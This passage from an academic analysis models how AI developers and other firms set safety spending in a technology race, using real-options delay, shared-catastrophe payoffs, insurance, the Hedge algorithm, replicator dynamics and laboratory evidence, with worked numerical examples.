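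A firm that adjusts its target to recent results can come to treat a higher level of danger as normal. Suppose a firm is used to 2 near misses a month and starts having 6, and each month it sets its new target halfway between the old target and the latest count. Its target rises to 4, then 5, then 5.5. After three months, 6 near misses is barely above the target, though the danger has not fallen. A fixed limit would prevent this, but a firm that reacts to every small deviation will also react to false alarms. Greve describes this trade-off for performance targets in general.

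### A simulation of AI developers

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six fictional AI developers that divide their budgets between research and development, safety and product work over 40 months. Language models make the developers' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

Under the fixed rules, a developer that has an accident moves money from R&D to safety. It moves 1% of its budget after a minor accident, 4% after a moderate one, 8% after a major one and 12% after a critical one. In each later month, it moves a further 40% of the amount it moved the month before. The budget that takes effect is the average of the last three monthly choices, to represent the time organisations need to carry out a decision.

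In Dave and colleagues' model, an accident causes a lasting increase in the share a developer spends on safety, although they describe the response as decaying. The monthly additions shrink, but each one is added to the previous month's share, and no rule moves money from safety back to R&D. The table shows the choices of a developer that starts with 15% for safety and has one critical accident. The last column shows what it would choose if each addition lasted only a month.

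| Months after the accident | Addition (points) | Chosen safety share | Share in effect | Chosen share if additions lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 27.0% | 19.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 31.8% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 33.7% | 30.8% | 16.9% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 15.8% |
| Long run | 0 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

Under the rules as written, one critical accident raises the safety share by 20 points for the rest of the run, unless the budget reaches one of the model's limits. With a small change in how the rule treats last month's budget, the model would instead predict that the share later declines.

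Developers in the simulation use their scores to update their beliefs about which abilities each benchmark, or standard test, rewards, but they do not estimate the risk of an accident in this way. The learning rate is 0.10 for safety-oriented developers, 0.20 for aggressive ones and 0.15 for the rest. At a rate of 0.20, if a developer's own level in an ability is 0.5, a score 0.1 higher than expected raises the estimated weight of that ability by 0.01, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

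Accidents are also common in the simulation. Safety spending and other factors raise or lower the monthly chance of an accident from a base of 20%, but it never falls below 2%, which is about 22% a year. Dave and colleagues built the simulation to generate hypotheses, mainly about whether benchmarks should be public, not to forecast safety budgets.

### Analysts and other firms' accidents

One objection to modelling firms this way is that they employ analysts and can learn from accidents elsewhere. Dave and colleagues allow for this indirectly. When enough accidents have accumulated for the media to report a crisis, every rule-based developer moves 4% of its budget to safety each month until the crisis ends.

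Learning from other firms' accidents works best in a large industry. If 50 firms each have an independent 2% yearly risk of an accident, the chance that none has one in ten years is about 1 in 24,000. With five firms it is 36%, so a race between a few leaders could easily go a decade without a warning. Learning from others also requires managers to accept that another firm's accident could have happened to them, which is easy to deny if its technology is different.

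Analysts can estimate a risk before any accident has happened, for example by studying how individual parts of a system fail. Their reports describe the risk to managers, and the students who read descriptions were much more willing to pay for protection. But managers also have their own experience. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents read that a small fraction of vaccinated children have serious side effects. Doctors know the same figures but have hardly ever seen such a case, and may worry less. Managers who have gone many years without an accident may likewise worry less about a risk described in an analyst's report.

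A simple model has the firm average the analysts' estimate of the risk with its own accident rate. In the earlier example, the programme cost 1 a year and saved 2. Suppose the analysts correctly put the risk at 2%, and the firm gives their estimate a weight of one half. After ten years without an accident, the firm will put the risk at 1%, and the programme will seem to save only as much as it costs. If the firm gave the analysts' estimate any less weight, it would cancel the programme. It would keep a programme that saved ten times its cost unless the weight fell below one tenth, so it would first cancel the programmes that save the least relative to their cost. After a decade with one accident, the firm would instead put the risk at 6% and would pay up to 6 a year for protection worth 2.

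## Modelling firms that hedge

A firm that does not fully trust either its own accident record or its analysts can hedge by choosing an action that will turn out tolerably whichever is right. Hedging usually leaves the firm somewhat worse off in the most likely case than if it had planned for that case alone. In models of technology races, firms hedge in three ways. A firm can delay a release until it knows more. It can protect itself against several possible losses by spreading its safety budget or buying insurance. It can also divide its projects between fast and careful development and shift the balance as results arrive. The first two normally involve calculation, because the firm has to estimate probabilities and losses. The third is adaptive, because the firm follows a fixed rule without estimating probabilities or forecasting what its rivals will do.

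### The value of waiting

Suppose a product has a 0.2 probability of being unsafe, and releasing an unsafe product loses the firm 100. A safe product earns 30 if released now, or 20 if released after a delay that reveals whether it is safe. Releasing now is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 on average, because the firm drops the product if it turns out to be unsafe. Waiting hedges against the loss of 100, but the firm earns 10 less in the most likely case, where the product is safe.

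A manager who asked only whether an immediate release would be profitable would go ahead, because it is worth 4. Mason and Weeds, in an article on irreversible investment, point out that this test treats the decision as now or never. Waiting is valuable because the firm remains free not to release. If it had to release after the delay whatever it learned, waiting would be worth −4. Waiting would also be better than immediate release only if the delay revealed more than 40% of unsafe products.

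Now suppose a rival takes the whole market during the delay with probability c. Waiting is then worth 16(1 − c), which exceeds 4 only if c is below 0.75. In the equilibrium models of release timing, c follows from the rival's best choice, but here the firm or the analyst has to supply it.

Rivalry can lengthen the wait. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000) models two firms deciding when to start research on a patent whose value fluctuates. A single firm should wait until the project's expected value exceeds its cost by a margin that grows with uncertainty. With an interest rate of 5% and no expected growth, Weeds's formula puts the required value at 1.9 times the cost if the patent's volatility is 20% a year, and 3.3 times if it is 40%. If starting first guaranteed the patent, fear of the rival would push this multiple down to 1. But discovery takes time,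 so the second firm to start can still win, and it starts sooner once the first has begun. In some cases each firm therefore holds back to avoid setting off the race, and both start later than a single firm would. Although these firms are waiting for news about the market rather than about danger, the model gives a reason not to assume that competition always reduces delay.

The danger may also appear only when people use the product. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, which requires the firm to scale the technology up. To learn by doing, the firm in the example could first release to a tenth of the market. If earnings and losses both shrink in proportion, this plan is worth 0.8 × (3 + 18) − 0.2 × 10 = 14.8, almost as much as waiting was when delay alone revealed the danger. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm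 cannot undo an increase in scale, so small steps are valuable because they let the firm choose to go no further. But some side effects appear only after enough time at a given scale, so a quick series of small releases could miss them.

### When a disaster would hurt every firm

So far, a firm that waited lost nothing if its rival released an unsafe product. Suppose instead that an unsafe product costs both firms 100 whoever releases it, and that the rival's product is as likely to be unsafe as the firm's own. Waiting is then worth 16(1 − c) − 20c, which exceeds the 4 from immediate release only while c is below one third. If the rival is certain to release, the firm gets 4 from going first and −20 from waiting. If the loss were 1,000, it would get −176 from going first and −200 from waiting, so it would still go first. The difference is 24 in both cases because the firm bears the same expected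 loss whichever firm releases.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan builds a whole race on this cancellation. The firm that deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if its system is safe, which happens with probability π. An unsafe system costs each firm D. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

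A firm prefers to go first when V is above I/π, regardless of D. Going first is profitable on average only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where a firm deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The table gives both thresholds for π = 0.8 and I = 10.

| Loss to each firm from a disaster | Prize above which a firm wants to go first | Prize above which going first is profitable |
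|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Only the second value rises with the loss, so a worse disaster widens the region.

These thresholds come from comparing first and second place at a single moment. They don't include the value of being able to wait, even though Tan places the model in the real-options tradition, which studies that value. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but a firm that waits never benefits because its rival deploys at once.

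The result depends heavily on that certainty. Unless the rival is certain to deploy, a large enough disaster deters the firm. In the earlier example, with a shared loss and a probability c that the rival goes first, the firm prefers to wait when the loss exceeds 5 × (24/(1 − c) − 16). This is 160 if c is 0.5, 1,120 if c is 0.9, and 11,920 if c is 0.99. Tan acknowledges that the result contrasts with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Their players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a shared danger limits the race because each firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

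The cancellation also requires the firms to be equally safe and equally exposed. If a firm thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, going first has an extra benefit of D(π_self − π_rival). With probabilities of being safe of 0.8 and 0.7, the benefit is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000, so a worse disaster gives this firm more reason to go first. A firm that thinks its rival is safer has the opposite incentive. If the firm that deploys bears an additional loss, such as legal liability, that loss does not cancel and makes early deployment less attractive.

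Tan concludes that a small disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race by itself. It would raise the firms' estimate of D, the size of a disaster, which has no effect on the decision to go first. Tan makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to bring in liability rules or a sharing of the prize. But even in Tan's model, a small disaster could delay deployment if it also led firms to think their systems were less likely to be safe. This would lower π and, because an unsafe system wins no prize, raise the prize needed to make them deploy. In the table's example, a fall in π from 0.8 to 0.5 raises that prize from 12.5 to 20.

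### Spreading the safety budget

A firm that expects trouble but doesn't know where can spread its safety spending. Suppose a system has either fault A, with probability 0.6, or fault B, with probability 0.4. Disaster is certain if the firm spends nothing against the actual fault, and each point of spending against that fault halves the chance. If the firm puts its whole budget of four points against A, the chance of disaster is 6% if the fault is A and 100% if it is B, an average of 44%. If it splits the budget evenly, the chance is 25% either way. The best split, 2.3 points against A and 1.7 against B, lowers the average only to 24.5%. An even split requires no estimate of the odds, so a firm using that rule of thumb could do almost as well here as one that calculated the best split.

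Spreading the points helps because returns diminish. The first point against fault A removes half of its danger, while the fourth removes only a sixteenth. If every point instead removed a quarter of the original danger, the firm would do better to put all four against A, which would leave an average danger of 40% rather than 50%.

The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With four points, it gives 43% of the money to the less likely fault. With one point it gives 21%, and below about 0.6 points it gives nothing. If a race reduces safety budgets, the less likely dangers should lose protection first, and an analyst who predicted only total spending would miss this.

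### When insurance raises safety spending

Insurance pays for harm, so it can make a firm less careful, an effect that economists call moral hazard. It can also make a firm more careful if the insurer charges less for lower risk. Suppose a precaution costs 0.5 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. An accident causes harm of 100, for which the firm is fully liable. The precaution prevents 1 of expected harm a year, and the table shows how much of this the firm itself saves.

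| | No insurance | Full cover, premium follows risk | Full cover, flat premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with assets of 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Firm with assets of 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The firm takes the precaution if doing so saves it more than 0.5. Flat-rate insurance therefore replaces safety spending at the richer firm, which would have taken the precaution if uninsured. Insurance with a risk-based premium raises safety spending only at the poorer firm, which has just 20 to lose when uninsured. But the poorer firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because even without the precaution its own expected loss is 0.4 a year, while the premium would be 2.

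*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses this reasoning to argue for compulsory insurance. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurers to improve safety most for rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than customers, because firms face little pressure from customers to prevent them. This depends on insurers observing what a firm does and pricing its cover accordingly. Insurers can inspect firms, make them bear part of each loss or refuse cover, but Trout notes that some have underpriced risk to win business.

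The best evidence comes from petrol stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) examines a switch from a state assurance programme to private insurance for leaks from underground fuel tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in one state over eight years, because private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks. This supports risk-based pricing over a state scheme, but the study does not compare insured firms with uninsured ones. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), a related study of such tanks, finds that fines after an accident give too little incentive because small firms escape them through bankruptcy.

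In a race, a precaution also slows the firm down. If the delay in the example cost the firm another 1 a year, the precaution would cost 1.5 in total and save 1 in premiums. The firm would skip it and pay the higher premium, even though the insurer had priced the risk correctly. Insurance also fails if the disaster leaves no one able to pay. For this reason, Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows.

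Insurance can increase total risk even if no firm becomes less careful. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms deciding whether to use AI tools that sometimes cause losses. At the end, 84% of firms used AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not, and average bankruptcies were 1.3 instead of 4.3. The simulation holds moral hazard constant, so it cannot show whether insurance replaces safety spending. But if each user's risk stayed the same, 13% more users would mean about 13% more accidents.

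### Shifting weight as results arrive

A firm that cannot estimate probabilities can still hedge by using the Hedge algorithm, which Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. The firm gives each possible action a weight and divides its effort in proportion to the weights. After each round it sees the loss from every action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates each weight:

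new weight = old weight × β^loss.

The firm chooses β between 0 and 1, and a lower β means faster adjustment. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) presents a version for a decision-maker that cannot divide its effort. This decision-maker picks one action at random, using the shares as probabilities, and has the same expected loss as one that divides its effort.

Suppose a firm divides its projects between fast and careful development, with equal starting weights and β = 0.5. Careful development costs 0.2 in every round. Fast development costs nothing unless there is an accident, which costs 1.

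| Round | Share of careful projects | Loss if all fast | Loss if all careful | Firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 47% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 43% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 57% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

After the fourth round, the careful share falls back to 53%. The firm has lost 0.96 in total, compared with 0.80 if it had always been careful and 1 if it had always been fast. Its regret, the difference between its loss and that of the best single action in hindsight, is 0.16.

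Freund and Schapire prove that, with N actions, T rounds and a suitable β, regret is at most

√(2T ln N) + ln N.

For two actions, this limit is about 12.5 over 100 rounds and 118 over 10,000. The limit per round falls from 0.125 to 0.012, so in the long run the firm does almost as well on average as if it had known the best action from the start. The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even one that a hostile rival picks after seeing how the firm has divided its effort.

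The firm needs to know what each action would have cost, which its own record may not show. The regret calculation also holds rivals' moves fixed, ignoring how rivals might have responded to a steadier policy. Two racing firms can therefore both have low regret even though each would earn more if both slowed down.

### When one loss ends the game

The guarantee is of little use if one of the losses is fatal. Hedge counts the worst outcome as a loss of 1. If that outcome is the firm's destruction, a regret of 12.5 allows the firm to be destroyed 12 more times than it would have been under the best action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees of this type assume the learner can recover from every mistake.

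A firm's losses add up across rounds, but its chance of surviving them all is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose a learning firm's chance of disaster is 10% in the first round and then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the round number, to 5% in round 4 and 1% in round 100. Its average risk per round tends towards zero, as a guarantee about averages would require. Yet the firm has only a 15% chance of surviving 100 rounds and a 2% chance of surviving 400.

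Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total probability of catastrophe, not the average per round, to approach that of a mentor whom the learner can ask for help. They prove that in general a learner that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The learner can succeed while asking less and less often if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and actions safe in one situation are usually safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that the total shrinks with the length of the planned period, not as time passes, so the learner has to set its level of caution for the whole period at the start.

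For a firm, the mentor could be an experienced engineer or an outside inspector, and paying for their advice would be part of its safety spending. A firm leading a race may find no one who already knows how to handle its technology safely.

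## Running the models on the same race

At many levels of risk, the outcome depends little on whether a firm calculates, copies, learns from its own results or hedges. In the reference race with a speed advantage of 1.5, Unsafe has a higher payoff against any rival when the risk of a setback is below 0.67, so firms tend towards it under every rule. At a risk of 0.7, where an Unsafe firm's adjusted payoff is q = 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, the rules can lead to different outcomes.

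| The firm's choice | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.45 | 0.225 |

If firms are calculating, as strategic models assume, this race has two equilibria, one with both firms Safe and one with both Unsafe. A firm gains only 0.05 by matching a Safe rival, but 0.225 by matching an Unsafe one.

In this race, a firm that cannot guess its rival's choice and hedges by seeking the best worst case will be Unsafe. It then gets at least 0.225, while a Safe firm may get nothing.

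### The starting share that Safe needs

Suppose a share x of firms is Safe and each firm races a rival picked at random. A Safe firm earns x/2 on average. An Unsafe firm earns qx + q(1 − x)/2, which simplifies to q(1 + x)/2. Safe firms therefore earn more when x exceeds q(1 + x), or

x > q/(1 − q).

This formula is a derivation from the payoffs, not a published finding, and the same goes for the worked numbers that follow from it.

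| Risk of a setback | q | Share of Safe firms above which Safe earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | None is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 18% |

The required share is 100% at a risk of 0.67, where all-Safe stops being an equilibrium, and 50% at 0.78, the copying threshold of Han and colleagues.

The replicator dynamics are a standard model of copying based on average payoffs. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the average. At a risk of 0.7, Safe therefore takes over if its share starts above 82% and dies out if it starts below. Han notes that replicator equations assume a large population. With only a few firms, chance can move the share across this threshold in either direction.

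The 82% threshold also applies to a calculating firm, as a level of confidence. If x is the probability that its rival will be Safe, the two average payoffs are the same as before, so the firm should be Safe only if it is more than 82% sure that its rival will be. Two calculating firms can therefore both be Safe if each is that sure of the other, whereas a population of copiers needs 82% of firms to be Safe already.

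### Two firms that learn

Now suppose two firms race repeatedly and both use the Hedge algorithm, which shrinks an action's weight according to its losses. Each is Safe with probability x, and after every race each learns what both actions would have earned on average. Let a payoff of 0.5 count as a loss of 0 and a payoff of 0 as a loss of 1, with β = 0.5. Each race then multiplies the odds of Safe by

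2^(0.55x − 0.45).

The exponent is zero when x is 82%, so the firms face the same dividing line as the copiers.

| Races completed | Chance of Safe, starting at 90% | Chance of Safe, starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | 93% | 54% |
| 20 | 95% | 19% |
| 30 | 97% | 1% |

The fall is much faster than the rise because Safe's advantage never exceeds 0.05, while Unsafe's grows to 0.225. A different β would change the speed but not the line, as long as both firms use the same β and start with the same chance of choosing Safe.

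Copying and learning agree here because they can both lead to the replicator equation. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) shows that the continuous-time version of Hedge follows this equation. Roth and Erev's reinforcement rule also follows it on average, apart from a speed factor that can differ between players. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) likewise treats the equation as the limit of standard learning rules as their steps become small. According to *Preference graphs* (2025), equilibria in which nobody randomises attract nearby paths under the replicator equation, which fits the pull towards all-Safe from one side of the line and all-Unsafe from the other.

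If the two firms start at different points, no single percentage divides the outcomes. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, find the boundary for coordination games, in which players do best by matching, from a quantity that stays constant along every path. Applied to the reference race, with m = q/(1 − q) and starting chances x and y on opposite sides of m, their method gives the boundary

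m ln x + (1 − m) ln(1 − x) = m ln y + (1 − m) ln(1 − y).

At a risk of 0.7, if one firm starts at 70%, the other must start above about 91% for both to end up Safe. If one starts at 50%, the other must start above 97.5%. So a very careful firm can make up for a less careful one, but within limits.

Panageas and Piliouras also suggest weighting each equilibrium by the share of random starting points that lead to it. In their stag hunt, a textbook coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium attracts 74% of starting points. By the same calculation, all-Safe in the reference race attracts about 9% at a risk of 0.7 and 60% at 0.8. These percentages are forecasts only if firms start at random, but they show roughly how fragile the all-Safe equilibrium is at 0.7.

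A firm that sees only its own payoffs changes its behavior much more erratically. Suppose two reinforcement learners each start with a propensity of 4.5 for Safe and 0.5 for Unsafe, which gives a 90% chance of Safe. If one goes Unsafe against a Safe rival and avoids a setback, it earns 1.5, and its chance of Safe drops to 4.5/6.5, or 69%. This is below the 82% line, so its rival would now earn more on average by being Unsafe. The chance of this happening in the first race is about 5%. With propensities ten times as large, the same outcome would lower the chance of Safe only to 87%.

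### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the four kinds of firm in six situations. Its entries come from applying each rule, not from published findings. The last column follows the Hedge algorithm. A firm that hedges by estimating probabilities would respond to news much as a calculating firm does, though perhaps with only part of its effort.

| Situation | Calculating firm | Copying firm | Experience-led firm | Hedging firm |
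|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival credibly announces that it will be Safe | Becomes Safe if it is now confident enough | No change, because nobody's earnings have changed | No change, because its own results are the same | No change until the rival acts |
| An accident reveals nothing new | No change, because the risk is the same | No change if it compares long-run averages; safer if it compares recent earnings | Spends more, then trims | Safer, because the accident counts as a loss |
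| A long quiet period | No change if it knows the hazard; cuts spending if it is unsure | Less safe if it compares recent earnings, because fast firms have done well | Trims, because cuts have done no visible harm | Less safe, because speed has cost nothing |
| The firm falls behind | Usually speeds up, because caution can no longer win | Copies the leader, whether fast or careful | Looks for lost time, often in testing | No change unless one action's losses change |
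| A new rival enters | Less safe at once, because its share of a tie shrinks | Less safe once Unsafe firms earn more | No change until it loses races or customers | No change until losses change |
| A court order keeps the only rival Safe | Becomes Safe at once | Stays Unsafe, because it still earns more than its rival | Stays Unsafe for a long time, because Unsafe now pays better than before | Becomes Safe slowly |

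Unlike a court order, an announcement about what a rival will do does not change the results. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Leaders of other American AI firms soon voiced support. At a risk of 0.7, such statements would make a calculating firm become Safe only if they raised its confidence in its rival above 82%. A rise from 40% to 70% would have no effect.

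An experience-led firm would not react to the statements. As *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* puts it, reinforcement learners have no knowledge of the game they are in. Rivals affect them only through the rewards they receive. When a rival does become Safe, an Unsafe learner's average payoff doubles from 0.225 to 0.45, which strengthens its tendency to choose Unsafe.

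The learning rules also respond to the court order at very different speeds. Once the rival is permanently Safe, a Hedge learner's odds of Safe double every ten races, so the learner that had fallen to 1% after 30 races would need about 61 more to return to even odds. A reinforcement learner also at 1%, with propensities totaling 5, would take more than 5,000 races on average just to double its odds, because each new payoff matters less as its propensities grow. Forecasts for two firms can therefore differ greatly even when both face the same dividing line.

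A copying firm with only one rival would never switch to Safe, because the Safe rival earns nothing. In a large industry, an order that made more than 82% of firms Safe would lead the rest to switch too, because most Safe firms would then race each other and earn 0.5.

When a firm falls behind, copying differs most clearly from the other rules if the leader is careful. Suppose a Safe leader has 50 steps left and a firm behind it has 60. If the firm stays Safe, it loses for certain. If it goes Unsafe, it finishes in the time the leader needs for 40 steps, so a calculating firm speeds up at any risk short of certain disaster, unless it expects the leader to respond. The follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model races too. A copying firm would instead become more careful, because it imitates its successful, careful rival.

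A new entrant reduces what a Safe firm gets from a tie. With three firms in each race and a risk of 0.7, three Safe firms get 0.33 each, while a lone Unsafe firm still gets 0.45. No starting share of Safe firms is then enough for copiers to settle on Safe. At a risk of 0.8, the third firm raises the share they need from 43% to 90%. A calculating firm can respond as soon as it hears of the entry, while other firms wait for results. In Polborn's model, where one firm's recklessness endangers everyone, entry gives calculating firms a reason to become more careful instead.

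### Why quiet years do not identify the rule

A calculating firm that is unsure of the hazard should cut safety spending after several years without an accident, because each such year is weak evidence that the danger is lower than the firm thought. A cut therefore doesn't show by itself that a firm is learning crudely from its own luck.

Suppose the firm's initial estimate is a yearly hazard of h, and it trusts this estimate as much as it would trust n years of records. Under a standard Bayesian model of rare events with a constant hazard, its estimate after t quiet years is

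h × n/(n + t).

If n is large, the estimate barely changes. But for a new technology the firm may have little evidence, so n may be small. The next table assumes that n is 5.4 years and that the firm's spending above some minimum is proportional to its estimate. It compares this firm with an experience-led one that cuts the same spending by 10% a year.

| Quiet years | Calculating firm's remaining spending | Experience-led firm's remaining spending |
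|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 59% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% |
| 20 | 21% | 12% |
| 40 | 12% | 1% |

For the first decade, the two firms' safety spending looks almost the same, though the calculating firm cuts faster at the start. Their spending diverges later because the calculating firm's record gets longer, so each additional year without an accident changes its estimate of the risk less. Few technology races will last long enough for an analyst to see this difference.

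The period after an accident is more informative. One accident raises the calculating firm's estimate to (hn + 1)/(n + t), where t now counts all years since the initial estimate. The estimate returns to h only when t reaches 1/h, however firmly the firm held its first estimate. At a hazard of 2% a year, that is 50 years after the initial estimate. The experience-led firm described earlier loses about two thirds of its extra spending within ten years.

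Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, apply similar reasoning to American firms located near a hurricane's path but not hit. Hurricanes are useful here because one strike does not change the chance of another. The firms raised their cash holdings by 1.1 percentage points of total assets compared with firms farther away, then returned to the old level after about 21 months. Dessaint and Matray note that managers who had learned something about a rare event would take many quiet years to unlearn it. They put a nearby firm's chance of being hit at 6%. If that is a yearly figure, the formula gives 17 years. Managers who had been unaware of the risk would have no reason to return to the old level.

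A quick reversal rules out learning with a full memory, but learners who forget or lack information about past events could still produce one. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, finds that flood insurance purchases in American communities rise by up to 9% after a flood, and that the increase fades over nine years. A model in which residents use the whole 50-year flood history cannot reproduce this pattern, but one in which they forget or lack information about past floods can. The effect fades faster in growing communities, so some of the forgetting may come from people moving house. Staff turnover could have the same effect in a firm, even if each manager reasons well from the accidents they know about.

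Forgetting can also be sensible. Flood and hurricane risks were roughly stable in these studies, so old events remained relevant, but a firm that has replaced its technology may rightly give little weight to an accident with the previous version.

### Observations that separate the two

The most useful evidence is a response that comes before any results have changed. Suppose a rival announces in June that it will launch a product in December, and a firm shortens its testing in July. The firm has not lost a sale and the rival has not earned anything from the product yet, so neither experience nor copying higher earners explains the change. A lack of response is weaker evidence, because a calculating firm may not believe the announcement or may not have crossed its threshold.

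Early responses can mislead too. Economists have tested whether smokers are forward-looking by studying what they do before a tax rise. *Price Isn't Everything* warns that other influences changing at the same time may cause the early response. In a technology race, news of a rival's launch might coincide with new demands from investors or a shortage of staff. A comparison firm that faces the same investors but not the same rival would help rule these out.

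An analyst can also look at how firms react to new information when there has been no accident. If a new engineering study doubles the estimated hazard, a calculating firm should immediately spend more on safety, while a purely experience-led firm should not. People may respond to both experience and calculation. In an experiment with farmers, *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?* (Cai and Song, 2015) found that playing an insurance game raised purchases of real weather insurance by 46% without changing how likely the farmers thought a disaster was. Telling farmers the probability of a disaster also raised purchases, and had the larger effect when farmers received both treatments. A firm's reaction to an accident therefore doesn't show that it would ignore its analysts.

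A calculating firm should also respond more to an accident at a company with similar technology than to one at a company whose methods it doesn't use. Gallagher found that households buying flood insurance made no such distinction. Unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded area increased their insurance by about a third as much as flooded communities did. The increase was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories. If firms, too, reacted the same way to every widely reported accident, that would be evidence that they weren't calculating carefully.

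Another possible test is to pay every firm an extra 1 per race, whatever it does. The payoff gap between Safe and Unsafe stays the same, so calculating, copying and Hedge firms should not change their behaviour. A reinforcement learner, however, adds the payment to the propensity of the action it has just used. If it chose Unsafe and suffered a setback, its propensity for Unsafe now rises by 1 instead of staying the same. In practice the payment would have to be too small to relieve a shortage of cash, because relieving one could change safety spending for other reasons.

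Telling one adaptive rule from another is even harder. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players who followed known learning rules and found that four statistical methods designed to identify those rules all had difficulty doing so. Company records contain far fewer decisions than an experiment and leave out much of what managers knew, so a close fit between one rule and a firm's past spending is poor evidence that the firm uses that rule.

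## Testing the predictions in laboratory races

In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs and risks and record what each player sees, so they can compare choices directly with a model's predictions. Most laboratory races concern research spending alone. They show whether people speed up and slow down when the models predict it, but not how much safety a firm would give up.

### Research races without a safety choice

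Harris and Vickers predicted that the leader in a race makes more effort than the follower. Daniel Zizzo tested their model in 2002 and found little support for it, as Kassab and Xie (2025) recount in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. Leaders invested no more than followers, and players did not adjust to the gap between them as the model predicted.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, ran laboratory races with uncertain progress, several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the parameters of these races determine whether firms keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader and total research falls. The players' strategies were far less sensitive to these changes, and in most versions one player tended to become entrenched as leader.

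Breitmoser and colleagues explained the results with quantal response, which assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. In the reference race, a common version of the rule is

probability of Safe = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(payoff of Safe − payoff of Unsafe))).

The formula looks like Han and colleagues' copying rule, but it compares the payoffs a player expects from its own two options, not the earnings of two firms. The precision parameter λ works like their selection strength, so a higher value means fewer mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium is still a strategic model, because players correctly anticipate how often their rivals will choose each action, mistakes included. *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method* (Eibelshäuser and Poensgen, 2019) extends the idea to games that unfold over time and proves that the predictions approach an ordinary equilibrium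 as precision rises.

If the risk of a setback in the reference race is 0.7, Safe yields a payoff of 0.5 against a Safe rival and Unsafe yields 0.45. A player who always picks the better action will choose Safe, but a player with λ = 4 will choose it only 55% of the time because the payoffs are so close. The table applies the formula to both players in the reference race, with a speed advantage of 1.5. It leaves out unstable equilibria between the values shown.

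| Risk of a setback | Share of Safe choices with no mistakes | λ = 20 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0% or 100% | 1% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0% or 100% | 8% or 98% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0% or 100% | 100% | 71% |

With λ = 4, behaviour changes gradually over a range in which the exact prediction jumps. Breitmoser and colleagues needed to explain this kind of pattern. A small change in a parameter can reverse which action is better while barely changing the difference in payoffs, so people who respond to the size of that difference will hardly react. Mistakes can also remove an equilibrium. At a risk of 0.9 and λ = 20, all-Unsafe is no longer an equilibrium because players would choose Safe by mistake often enough to make Safe the better choice.

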